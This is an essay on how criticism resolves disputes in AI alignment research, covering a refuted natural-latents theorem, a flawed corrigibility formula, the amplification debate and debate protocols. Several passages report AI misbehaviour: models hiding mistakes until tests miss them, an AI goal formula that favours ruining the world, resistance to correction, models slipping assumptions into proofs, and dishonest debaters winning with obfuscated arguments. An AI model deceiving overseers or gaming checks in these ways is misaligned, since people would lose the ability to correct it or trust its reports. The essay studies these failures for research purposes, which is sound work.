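The authors' first reply to Gillen also defended the proof by noting that the series is multiplied by the probability p, which goes to zero, so the troublesome term goes to zero with it. This is true, but the terms that the proof keeps go to zero equally fast, so the relative error remains. In the next update under the same comment, the authors accepted the flaw and thanked the critics. They then altered the critics' code and found distributions that broke the bound by as much as they liked, so no larger constant could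 save the theorem. In one of these distributions, some outcomes had probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰.

A few comments were enough to clear up a smaller disagreement. The critics had reported a ratio of 9.77 for a variant that also counted the error on mediation, but one of the authors got 3.4 from the same numbers. Gillen explained that one calculation divided by the largest of the original errors and the other by their sum.

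### From refutation to repair

The authors reported their progress in numbered updates, including the attempts that failed. By the third update, they thought there was an over 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They considered measuring errors only on what an agent observes, leaving out the latent variables. Gillen asked whether this would make the redundancy conditions trivially true, and the authors agreed that the proposed form did not work for those conditions. They then conjectured a general rule for how errors accumulate when one imposes several conditions in turn. Lorell refuted the general version numerically, but a narrower version survived. The seventh update contained a proof of that version for the redundancy conditions, found after an evening's back and forth with a language model.

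On 31 October Lorell posted a replacement for the refuted theorem. It measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of two distributions from their average. The square root of this divergence is a true distance, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The original proof needed this property and tried to get it from the approximation.

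If the two redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the new theorem limits the error after resampling to (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both errors are 0.01, the limit is (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09, which is again nine times the original. The theorem also gives a similar limit for mediation, which the first theorem did not cover. However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so when the two errors are equal and larger than about 0.077, the limit is higher than any possible error.

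Lorell did not present this as a full fix. The original claim about KL divergence was still false, and Lorell did not yet have a principled reason to prefer the new measure or to convert the rest of the theory to it. The authors added a notice to the post with the larger theorem, and the forum version of *Natural Latents* was updated to say that the supporting proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was open again. The translation theorem for Alice and Bob still held, because its proof does not use resampling, but the authors could no longer be sure that every stochastic latent has a deterministic counterpart.

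Harwood and Gillen still thought the larger theorem was true. It holds when the errors are exactly zero, and in their searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. These searches covered variables with two or three possible values and took tens of hours of computing time. In January 2026 they published their unsuccessful attempts at a proof. One attempt used the fact that there is always a deterministic latent whose error is no larger than the smallest of three quantities: the information that observations X and Y share, the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better.

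A reader showed in one comment that this route to a proof fails. Suppose X and Y are strings of 200 random bits, with the first 100 bits the same in both and the rest independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet each of the three quantities is 100 bits. Harwood and Gillen thanked the reader. The example does not refute the conjecture itself, because the latent in it is deterministic.

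### A formula for corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct, change or shut it down. Most plans that include it treat it as one aim among several. In 2024 Harms proposed making it the only aim, under the name Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), because almost any other goal gives a capable system a motive to resist correction. The system cannot pursue that goal once people have shut it down or changed it. An AI that cares only about being correctable has no such motive, and if its developers get it slightly wrong, it may still help them find and fix the mistake.

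Harms also tried to express the idea in mathematics. The AI would maximise a person's "power", roughly the difference that the person's choices make to how well their values fare. If the person's action fully reveals the values behind it, and the AI can bring about whatever outcome it likes, the formula reduces to:

power = E[v(f(v′,v))] − E[v(f(v′,v′))]

Here f is the AI's policy. It takes the values the person really holds and the values their action expresses, in that order, and picks an outcome, which v scores. E is the average over v and v′, drawn independently from the same range of possible values. In the first term, someone who holds v′ acts as if they held v. In the second, they act on v′, but v still scores the result. Harms subtracted the second term so that a person whose choices made no difference would have zero power.

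The subtraction causes the problem. Suppose two value systems are equally likely. Each gives a score of 1 to its preferred outcome, 0 to the other's and −10 to a ruined world. An obedient AI always delivers the outcome the person requests through their action. A second AI does the same when the action conflicts with the person's real values, but ruins the world when the action matches them.

| Values v and v′ | Obedient AI | AI that ruins the world on a match |
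|---|---|---|
| The same (half of cases) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Different (half of cases) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ruinous AI scores eleven times as high, and the gap would grow if the ruin were worse. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the damage doesn't affect the total. When they differ, the damage lowers the subtracted term and so raises the total. People who use an AI normally act on the values they have, so the case where v and v′ match is the one that would occur.

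Harms had expected obedience because the AI chooses the outcome in the subtracted term without knowing v, and so should not be able to aim for a low score under v. But it can do so without knowing v if some outcomes are terrible by nearly everyone's values.

Deleting the subtracted term fixes the example, because the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But Harms objected that when someone's instructions are ambiguous, this AI would favour whichever values are most common or simplest. Since most values are easier to satisfy with more resources, the AI might then gather power while waiting for clearer instructions. Another repair keeps the subtraction but draws the person's real values in the second term separately from the action. The obedient AI then scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25, and this margin stays the same however bad ruin is, because on average the damage cancels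 between the two terms. Harms found this version complicated, doubted that it still described power, and recommended abandoning the formula.

### What Harms conceded and what Harms still defends

Harms announced the flaw in November 2025 and added warnings to the original posts. Harms had found it while working through a small example that another forum user had asked about. No reader had pointed it out. Few people had gone through the mathematics, and Harms knew of no colleague at the institute who had examined it closely. The 2024 posts had already cautioned readers against relying on formal measures of this kind.

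In the same announcement, Harms withdrew two claims that no calculation could have refuted, and Gillen had helped change Harms's mind about both. The first was that corrigibility has an "attractor basin", so that an AI which starts out nearly corrigible will tend, with its developers' help, to become more so, as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl. Gillen persuaded Harms that this image obscures a difficulty. It arranges possible AI systems by how corrigible they are, but developers change a system by adjusting its parameters or design. Two systems that are almost equally corrigible may have very different parameters or designs. The last improvement might require a completely different kind of network, and a change that large could lose the corrigibility already gained.

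The second was that developers could keep finding and correcting faults until the system was fully corrigible. After conversations with Gillen and Wentworth, Harms came to expect the signs of a fault to disappear long before the fault itself. A developer who sees a model conceal a mistake can train it until no test detects concealment, without learning whether the model has stopped concealing mistakes or now conceals them in ways the tests miss. With most products, developers would eventually find out through use, but with a very capable AI they could find out too late. Harms now thinks that developers would need a much better theory of how such systems work to know what to test for.

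Harms would prefer that nobody build such an AI yet, but still considers corrigibility the best single target for anyone who does. Harms argues that corrigibility is simpler to specify than everything people value, that a near miss leaves some chance of recovery, and that other goals added alongside it would tend to override it. In a debate recorded for the podcast *Doom Debates* in late 2025, Harms defended this view against Gillen, who doubted that the approach would make a superintelligent system safe early enough to matter. Neither had a counterexample like the one that ended the argument about resampling. The wider dispute over corrigibility has gone on in comment threads for years.

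### Who looks, and what they can check

The difference between eight weeks and more than a year had little to do with how hard the mathematics was. The resampling error involves a limit with numbers that ordinary computer arithmetic can't handle, while the error in the power formula is visible in a two-row table.

One reason is that Gillen and Harwood wanted to use the resampling theorem with a better constant, so they had to understand every step and calculate actual ratios. Readers of CAST could follow Harms's argument and decide whether corrigibility was a good target without ever evaluating the formula. The claims also differed in form. The resampling theorem limited the error to nine times the original, so a single ratio above nine would disprove it. Harms argued in prose, without stating a theorem, that an AI maximising power would be obedient, so a reader had to devise a test before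 running it. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

A famous problem attracts far more checking. On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, sent specialists a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Whether the two are the same is the central question of theoretical computer science, and the answer carries a million-dollar prize. Within days the manuscript was online, and mathematicians and computer scientists, including Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, were examining it in the comments on Richard Lipton's blog and collecting objections on a wiki.

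Some critics tested the proof's strategy before they had finished reading the details. Deolalikar argued that certain random logic puzzles are hard because their solutions fall into widely separated clusters. Critics pointed to a related kind of puzzle, XORSAT, whose solutions form similar clusters but which computers solve quickly with the elimination method from school algebra. An argument from clusters alone would therefore wrongly prove that XORSAT is hard. Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that the proof used, then wrote to Deolalikar that the proof dealt with only a restricted class of formulas, and so with only part of P. Lipton's blog published the letter on 12 August, and within a few days hardly any specialist expected the proof to be repaired.

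Deolalikar did not publicly accept this. He announced that he had dealt with the objections and would send a revised version to a journal, but no accepted proof followed, and the question is still open. The critics were finished in about a week, but the dispute never ended in the sense of author and critics accepting the same answer. The criticism was of high quality in both cases, but Wentworth and Lorell conceded within days because their two critics, Gillen and Harwood, could give them a distribution to run through their own code. Deolalikar's critics had shown that his argument was incomplete, so he could still hope to complete it.

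### Machine-checked proofs and AI searches

Harwood and Gillen guessed in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the conjecture within a year or two. Seven months later, on 11 August, Lorell (2026) announced a proof in *Redux*, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. The kernel would reject an unjustified approximation like the one in the resampling proof.

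For any two observations with finitely many possible values, the new theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The larger claim of August 2025 was therefore right even though its proof was wrong, but the constant was much worse than the nine its authors thought they had. Readers and their AI models soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96. A reader also produced a Lean proof that the constant cannot be lower than 1.948, so there are worse cases than the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen had found in their searches. The first proof of the theorem gives little idea of why it is true, and Lorell, who described the proof as unfit for human company, had not studied how it worked.

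When Lean has checked a proof, critics no longer need to check its steps, but they do have to check that the theorem is the one the author intended. A commenter on *Redux* had seen AI models slip in extra assumptions to make a proof easier. Before Lorell's announcement, this commenter had independently written the same conjecture in Lean by hand, and was able to connect Lorell's proof to that version with a little code and run it through a stricter checker. Another reader extended the result to more than two observations and was happy with the formal definitions after looking them over, but then noticed that the theorem applied to a weaker form of redundancy than the intended one and had to extend it again. Lean had not caught this because the proof was valid for the theorem as stated.

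Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* formalizes a version of the debate method in Lean. The code defines the protocol, the honest players and correctness in one file and puts the details of the proof in another. A critic can therefore focus on whether the definitions describe debate as it would be used in practice, and leave Lean's kernel to check the proof.

AI models also find counterexamples. One reader of *Redux* wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must be at least as good at mediation as the stochastic one and only the redundancy error may grow. Another reader posted a refutation by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X in a random one in a hundred cases and is otherwise blank. This improves mediation very slightly and adds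 a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent cannot reveal X only occasionally. It either stays constant, which does not improve mediation, or has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. If the stochastic latent reveals X once in a thousand cases, the ratio is about a thousand, so no constant factor can bound the increase in redundancy error. The first reader agreed that the stronger version was false and began looking at a weaker one.

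A search that finds no counterexample is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. When Lorell posted the Jensen–Shannon theorem in 2025, a reader had an AI model write a program to look for counterexamples. The reader reported that it found none, but also that they had not read the code. To avoid numerical trouble, the program's main search treated every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, so it could not have represented the distribution with probabilities near 10⁻⁹⁰ that had disproved the previous theorem.

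A counterexample to the power formula would have been easy to find by exhaustive search. With two value systems and three possible outcomes, there are only 81 policies, and a program that tried them all would have ranked the ruinous one first. But the programmer would have had to think of including a ruined world among the outcomes. If the only outcomes are the two that somebody wants, there are 16 policies, and the obedient one ranks first.

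## Arguing about a proposal in a comment thread

Disputes over conceptual claims rarely end as quickly as the one over Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's plan could not produce an AI system that was both powerful and safe. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but not the conclusion, and the two never agreed.

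### How iterated amplification works

Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, was to build up to a very capable system in small steps, so that the overseer would always be a little more capable than the model being trained.

The process starts with a person and a weak AI assistant that the person can trust. To answer a hard question, the person splits it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the assistant and combines the answers. This step is called amplification because the group can answer questions that neither the person nor a single assistant could. In the next step, called distillation, developers train a new model to do what the group does using much less computation. The new model is better than the old assistant but not as good as the group. Copies of it replace the assistants, and the process repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. It searched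 through many sequences of moves, trained a network to predict the result of the search, and used the improved network to guide the next search.

According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, most of the plan's safety comes from oversight rather than imitation. The group asks the new model to explain its actions, examines a few randomly chosen explanations in great detail, and penalises the model heavily for any sign of deception. Christiano also wanted the model to be corrigible, so that it would ask its overseer when it was unsure. He expected a somewhat corrigible model to want to become more so.

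Even a group of well-meaning assistants can go wrong. In one of Zhu's examples, an operator wants YouTube to earn more money. Some assistants suggest increasing views, and others, who don't know what the views are for, count each one three times. Zhu listed four open problems: how to amplify a system without introducing such failures, how to guarantee good behaviour in the worst case, how to read what a network has learned, and how to define corrigibility formally.

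### Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano's replies appeared between the paragraphs of the criticism. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole plan work. Whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano could answer by adjusting one part of the plan, but Yudkowsky thought that the adjustment made some other difficulty worse. Three of the choices show the pattern:

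| Choice | Difficulty with one option | Difficulty with the other |
|---|---|---|
| How long each simulated person works | In a day, they cannot learn enough to understand the larger problem | If each works for a month, developers cannot collect enough examples for training |
| How closely the model imitates people | To imitate them exactly, it must already be more capable than they are | If it imitates them loosely, it may do harm that nobody can detect |
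| How many models developers compare | With one, they must already know that they can trust it | With a million, the cost is about a million times as high |

To illustrate the first difficulty, Yudkowsky imagined assistants who know arithmetic and have only one day each, enough time to learn algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. The only way he could see was for them to follow written rules they did not understand, like the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language. The assistants' good intentions would then make no difference, because none of them could tell whether the calculus was being used for a good or bad purpose.

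Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. He argued that harmful behaviour results from specific pressures in how a system searches or learns, and he hoped to combine the assistants without introducing those pressures. He believed experiments could show how finely people can divide intellectual work, but first he wanted Yudkowsky to specify which tasks he expected to fail.

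The second difficulty was side effects. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky was excited by the idea of imitating a decent person exactly, because the copy would have no hidden purposes that the person lacked. However, imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like a particular master that a scholar cannot tell the difference takes more skill than beating the master. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore be dangerous itself. An imitation that is only good enough to fool people offers no protection against harm they can't see.

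Christiano agreed with this too, but he was relying on a more capable overseer that could look inside the model, and on methods for finding rare situations where it behaves badly, rather than on exact imitation. He said that if Yudkowsky could show either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". Language models have since weakened the objection, because they imitate human writing well and were built without a superintelligence. But writing that passes for human is the looser kind of imitation, so their success does not answer the worry about hidden harm.

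The third difficulty concerned a version of the plan that Christiano no longer defended. In an earlier conversation, he had suggested training a million models and removing any whose predictions turned out to be dishonest. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take around 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day. Christiano replied that it had been one of several suggestions, that he had since become pessimistic about it, and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

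### Where the exchange stopped

Yudkowsky concluded that the method could not produce a safe, powerful system unless its developers already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano said the problems were real but didn't understand why Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He added that the research at Yudkowsky's own institute would run into most of the same problems. By the end, the two largely agreed on what the problems were but disagreed about how hard they would be to solve, and a counterexample can't show how hard a problem is to solve.

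The comments came closer to testing the proposal. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break even a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether any had appeared. "I think not," Christiano answered. He reported reasonable progress on easier problems, though much slower than he had hoped, and told the reader to count it as further evidence if things didn't look much better in another year. A missed date is weak evidence that a method cannot work, since research often runs late, but both sides could interpret it the same way.

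By April 2021 Christiano had moved on from iterated amplification to another project. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, he listed the theoretical work he was proudest of. The list ran from his early ideas through iterated amplification to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and starting his current project. He did not specify the limits or mention Yudkowsky's objections. ARC published its report on ELK that December. A reader of both threads might guess that Yudkowsky had been right, but Christiano may have found other limits or a better idea.

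In the same thread, Christiano thought he could state Yudkowsky's view of alignment about as well as anyone outside the institute, though some of Yudkowsky's opinions still surprised him. Later that year, the two joined a series of arranged discussions with Soares, Shah and the researcher Richard Ngo. The series ended in early 2022 with a public call for questions (*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, 2022). Over four years of argument, their understanding of each other had improved more than their agreement.

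### A survey of plans that "miss the hard bits"

In July 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen plans in the post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He thinks the hard part is a sudden jump in ability that he calls the sharp left turn, which is also behind his objection to ELK. He expects whatever kept a system's goals in line to stop working at that point, and compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced a species that invented birth control. Soares judged that at least nine of the approaches assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. He thought three others addressed part of it, and that one or two more might. His own institute supported those three, which he said was no coincidence, since it tries to fund everyone whose work he considers relevant.

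Most of the survey consists of imaginary conversations between Soares and the researchers he criticises. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the researchers. He had shown a few of them their conversations before publishing, but this delayed the post so much that he skipped the rest and hoped people would correct any mistakes in the comments. This saved Soares time but left the researchers to find and correct errors that readers had already seen.

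Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were working on how an AI system should extend its goals to new situations, asked Soares to quote them directly. They had published a test that uses pictures of faces whose expressions contradict the words written across them, such as a smiling face labelled "SAD". A system trained only on pictures where the two matched should detect that it could have learned either feature, and ask people which one they meant. Armstrong saw this as a first step towards systems whose goals adapt as their understanding grows. Soares thought it was a sensible precaution that did little to explain how to give a very capable system a goal in the first place. He also admitted he did not fully understand the proposal.

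Soares had argued in his criticism of ELK that a system might gain abilities without gradient descent, as people do from textbooks. Christiano replied in a long comment that ARC already considered such cases, including systems that search for good plans internally, contain patterns of thought that compete for influence, learn to improve their own reasoning, or design new algorithms. He thought some of these posed real problems, but none ruled out ARC's approach. In his view, Soares's sense of where the difficulty lay had not yet had enough "contact with either reality or with formal reasoning".

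Soares and Christiano disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof. Soares wanted each plan's author to explain how it would survive the sharp left turn, while Christiano wanted Soares to describe the turn in enough detail for someone to check whether a plan survived it. Christiano had the better case, because an author cannot test a plan against a danger that nobody has described. His builder-breaker game puts the burden on the builder, but only after the breaker has described a concrete way the plan could fail.

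Another commenter thought the comparison with evolution was weak evidence, and that the way people learn their values during their lifetimes is a much better guide to what training does to an AI system. Neither reply ended the dispute. ARC continued its work on ELK, and Soares and Yudkowsky argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody has a workable plan.

### Natural abstractions and corrigibility

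Soares rated Wentworth's research on natural abstractions highest among the plans from outside his own institute. The idea is that different minds studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts, so people could learn to recognise an AI system's concepts. Soares thought the research would solve a large part of the alignment problem if it succeeded, but he did not expect it to succeed and promised to write up his doubts.

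Two reviews followed in 2023. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, restated the programme's claims and theorems in the reviewers' own words before criticising them. They argued that the theorems did not yet support the claim that different minds converge on the same concepts, and that the programme needed more precise definitions and more experiments. Soares published a separate review, which he called rough and incomplete. Wentworth answered in the comments and continued the programme. His theorem with Lorell about translating between two agents' concepts was much more precise, so Gillen and Harwood could later find a definite error in the work around it. Researchers still disagree about whether real neural networks use concepts of this kind.

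A claim that seems to fit any evidence is harder to deal with. Some researchers told Soares that if he was right, they would find out when language models proved oddly bad at ethical questions, and could change their minds then. He objected that his view did not predict this, and that he expected little more warning than people already had. That may be true, since some dangers arrive without warning, but it also means that a decade of well-behaved models would hardly count against his view.

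In a 2025 LessWrong thread on why corrigibility is hard, critics complained that pessimists count every result in their favour. A pessimist can treat a model that resists retraining as evidence that AI systems resist correction, and say that a model that accepts retraining was too weak to resist or was hiding its intentions. Each interpretation is reasonable on its own, but together they make the experiment useless for deciding who is right. Optimists can do the same by calling every failure a quirk of one model and every success a general result. The dispute about corrigibility is still open.

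### How threads go wrong

Some threads stall because people use the same word for different things. Christiano used HCH for an imaginary arrangement in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. He later used it for a stronger version in which the copies can also talk to each other directly and share a memory. Zhu noted that most people still thought it meant the original version. Objections about how little each copy can know are much stronger against the original. A typical sign of such confusion is that two people accept the same sentence but draw opposite conclusions from it. The confusion can be easy to fix. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's post used "corrigible" for a system that does only what its overseer would approve of, someone asked whether that was a different idea, and the commenter edited the post.

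Summaries cause similar trouble. Shah's newsletter, which covers new alignment research, summarized one of Christiano's replies as a claim that there is "no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A commenter replied that this was why they didn't trust Christiano not to destroy the world. Christiano pointed out that he had described removing the pressure as a goal, and asked where he had claimed to have achieved it. He suggested that a fairer criticism would be that nothing he had written gave any real reason to expect success.

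Someone replying in a thread can also answer every paragraph of a criticism and still miss its main point. Yudkowsky's strongest objection was that the parts of the plan did not work together. In the exchange, Christiano replied to the parts one by one and never described a single version of the plan with every choice made. The format encouraged this, because a reply under a paragraph tends to deal with that paragraph. Readers could be impressed by how many objections he had answered and not notice that the strongest one was unanswered.

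Well-known people get attention and agreement that their arguments may not deserve. When someone asked Christiano how his research might turn out to have done harm, two of his answers were that other people might feel they had to engage with his ideas to be taken seriously, and that he might persuade many people of something false. On the other side of the dispute, Yudkowsky repeatedly said that plans were doomed, and some forum users took this to mean that less famous people should keep their ideas to themselves. These are impressions, and nobody can count the objections that people decided not to post.

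In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community's web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce each other. Someone may learn the community's assumptions on a forum, enter a contest that rests on them, and then get a job with the people who judged it. The study does not measure how often deference leads to a wrong answer, but it helps explain why a busy comment thread may contain few independent opinions.

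There may also be very few people who understand a proposal well enough to criticise it. Zhu wrote the FAQ after many conversations with Christiano, yet Christiano asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts. In the final version, Zhu was still confused about how HCH related to the systems the method would produce. Yudkowsky, who had also discussed the plan with Christiano at length, warned that he might be attacking a straw man.

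### What threads do well

Despite these problems, many readers found the exchange on iterated amplification useful. One had never seen two people with deep disagreements argue about Christiano's work in public. Another said Zhu's FAQ had helped bring them into the research. When someone suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano should spend a weekend settling their differences in private, another reader objected that nobody else would learn how they had done it.

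Critics whom an editor would not have thought to invite can also join a thread. The reader who asked about Christiano's overdue demonstrations needed only the date of the original comment to see that they were late. An editor choosing reviewers for a paper on information theory might not have thought of Gillen and Harwood, who had only wanted to win a bounty.

Journals make this kind of criticism much harder. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke et al., 2022) examined 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 fields, and found that only 207 accepted criticism of papers they had published. Those that set limits typically allowed about 1,000 words and 12 weeks. Yudkowsky's criticism was far longer, and the question about the demonstrations came two years late. In a random sample of 2,066 articles from the journals that accepted criticism,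 only 39, or 1.9%, had received published criticism.

### Who gets an answer

Authors often ignore criticism even where it is easy to publish. *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters to the editor* (Gøtzsche et al., 2010) examined 350 research papers from 2005 to 2007 in the *BMJ*, a medical journal whose website lets readers respond to papers. For 105 of them (30%), readers had raised a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. The authors replied in 47 of those cases (45%).

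The editors rated answered and unanswered criticisms as equally severe on average, so readers could infer little about how serious an objection was from an author's silence. The editors and the critics then rated how well each reply dealt with the problem, from 1 (fully) to 3 (not at all). The editors' average was 1.4 and the critics' was 2.3. Critics may be hard to please, or they may notice evasions that an editor misses. Either way, onlookers can believe that an author has dealt with an objection even when the critic disagrees.

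Authors who reply to criticism also rarely change their conclusions. Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 pieces of criticism in their sample, and authors had replied to 44. In 41 of those replies (93%), they maintained that their original conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely right, since critics make mistakes too, but this format doesn't seem to often lead both sides to the same answer.

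These figures come from journals, where authors have careers and citations to protect, and forum authors may behave differently. Every forum comment has a date and a name, so someone could check by sampling alignment proposals, picking out the serious objections, and counting how many got a reply and how many led to a change.

### What to ask for when a thread stalls

When an author and a critic begin to repeat themselves, the critic can restate the proposal and ask the author to correct the restatement. Zhu did this with Christiano, and removed several serious errors before other people could argue about them. The author can also write out one complete version of the plan with every choice made, as Yudkowsky's objection to iterated amplification called for. The critic then has to criticize that version, and the author cannot answer an objection by changing one part without showing how the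 change affects the rest.

Looking for the point at which an intuition changes also helps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could safely divide up a scientific problem that would take a brilliant person a year. Christiano asked whether the commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist working for a year. The commenter did not. Their doubt was about scientists with only ten minutes each, who would spend all their time catching up on what others had done. Within two comments, the dispute had narrowed from whether people can divide intellectual work to how small the pieces can be, which an experiment can begin to measure.

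If the two sides still disagree, either can list possible sources of the disagreement and ask the other to choose. Christiano offered Soares such a list. Soares might think that one of the four ways of gaining abilities was fatal to ARC's approach, or have a fifth in mind. He might expect trouble without being able to give an example, or think that there were too many problems to solve in time. Both would then know what to discuss next, though only the first two answers would give ARC a particular case to work on.

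Some disagreements will remain unresolved. The author can then state the strongest remaining objection at the top of the original post, in words the critic accepts, and explain why it didn't persuade them. If the author later abandons the proposal, they should also note there whether the objection contributed to that decision.

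## Turning an objection into a theorem or an experiment

Many objections rest on a single assumption that somebody could prove, refute or measure. Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. In 2020 two researchers raised an objection to it after watching people try it. Theorists responded by changing the rules, and by 2026 several teams had trained language models to debate. A proposal for AI systems that would let people switch them off also began in forum posts and was later tested in training experiments.

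### Why a weak judge might be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example about where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places, because good debaters go straight to the point that decides the matter.

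The formal claim about PSPACE builds on the same back-and-forth. Without help, a judge limited to quick calculations can answer only the questions it can work out itself. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check. Each further reply lets it answer harder questions, and if debates can be longer for longer questions, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The judge can check whether one number is prime, but can't check a billion. The first debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. A liar always loses if the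 opponent knows at every split which half contains the mistake. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

The 2018 paper also reported a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and because they searched through thousands of continuations before each move, an honest debater was rarely short of computing power.

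### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or changing what their words meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop this, for example by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of an earlier statement. In the human trials, a teammate played the copy. But they found no rule to stop a dishonest debater from giving a long argument that both debaters know contains an error neither can locate.

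For example, suppose two debaters argue about whether an enormous number is prime. A quick test shows them both that it isn't, but if it is the product of two huge primes, no known method finds those primes in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. To say which range does contain one, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number.

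The danger comes from arguments with far more steps than anyone can check, but a 100-step argument can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose one step is false and the conclusion needs all of them. An honest debater who knew which step was false could narrow the argument to that step by halving it seven times, then show the step to the judge. A debater who doesn't know has to pick a step at random, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will look at a true one. With ten random checks, the false argument still passes 90% of the time and a sound one always passes, so a judge who started with 50% confidence in the argument should have only about 53% after it passes. To have a 90% chance of catching the mistake, the judge must check 90 steps.

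A liar can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a claim A that neither side can settle, and asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but which one depends on whether A is true. The liar can then split each assertion in the same way, using another undecided claim. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, one of which is false.

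Barnes and Christiano thought the prime-number trick would not fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain why the argument looks suspicious. They were more worried about the physics problems. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and it would look much like an honest one. Irving and others had warned years earlier that honest play might take more computing power than a debater has. The trials added informal evidence that people can exploit this limit in ordinary language. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, but the project had not tested this systematically.

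The 2018 theorem was still correct, but its assumption of unlimited computing power now looked like the weak point. Christiano had helped write both the proposal and the objection, and Irving later agreed with the critics, in a paper he co-wrote, that the assumption is too strong.

### New rules for the game

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument in language the judge can follow. The honest debater could then check every step and quote the false one. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out.

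Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2023, has much the same strength and limit. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out the full argument, which is easy only when it is short, say 100 steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 explanation of the problem, points out that an AI system's own reasoning can be short even when the version a person could judge is too long to write out. For example, if the length of the human version were the cube of the AI's, a million steps would become a billion billion.

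*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to short debates but gave the second debater an easier job. One system, the prover, splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and does not have to find a false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it was right about the direction, and loses points if it was wrong.

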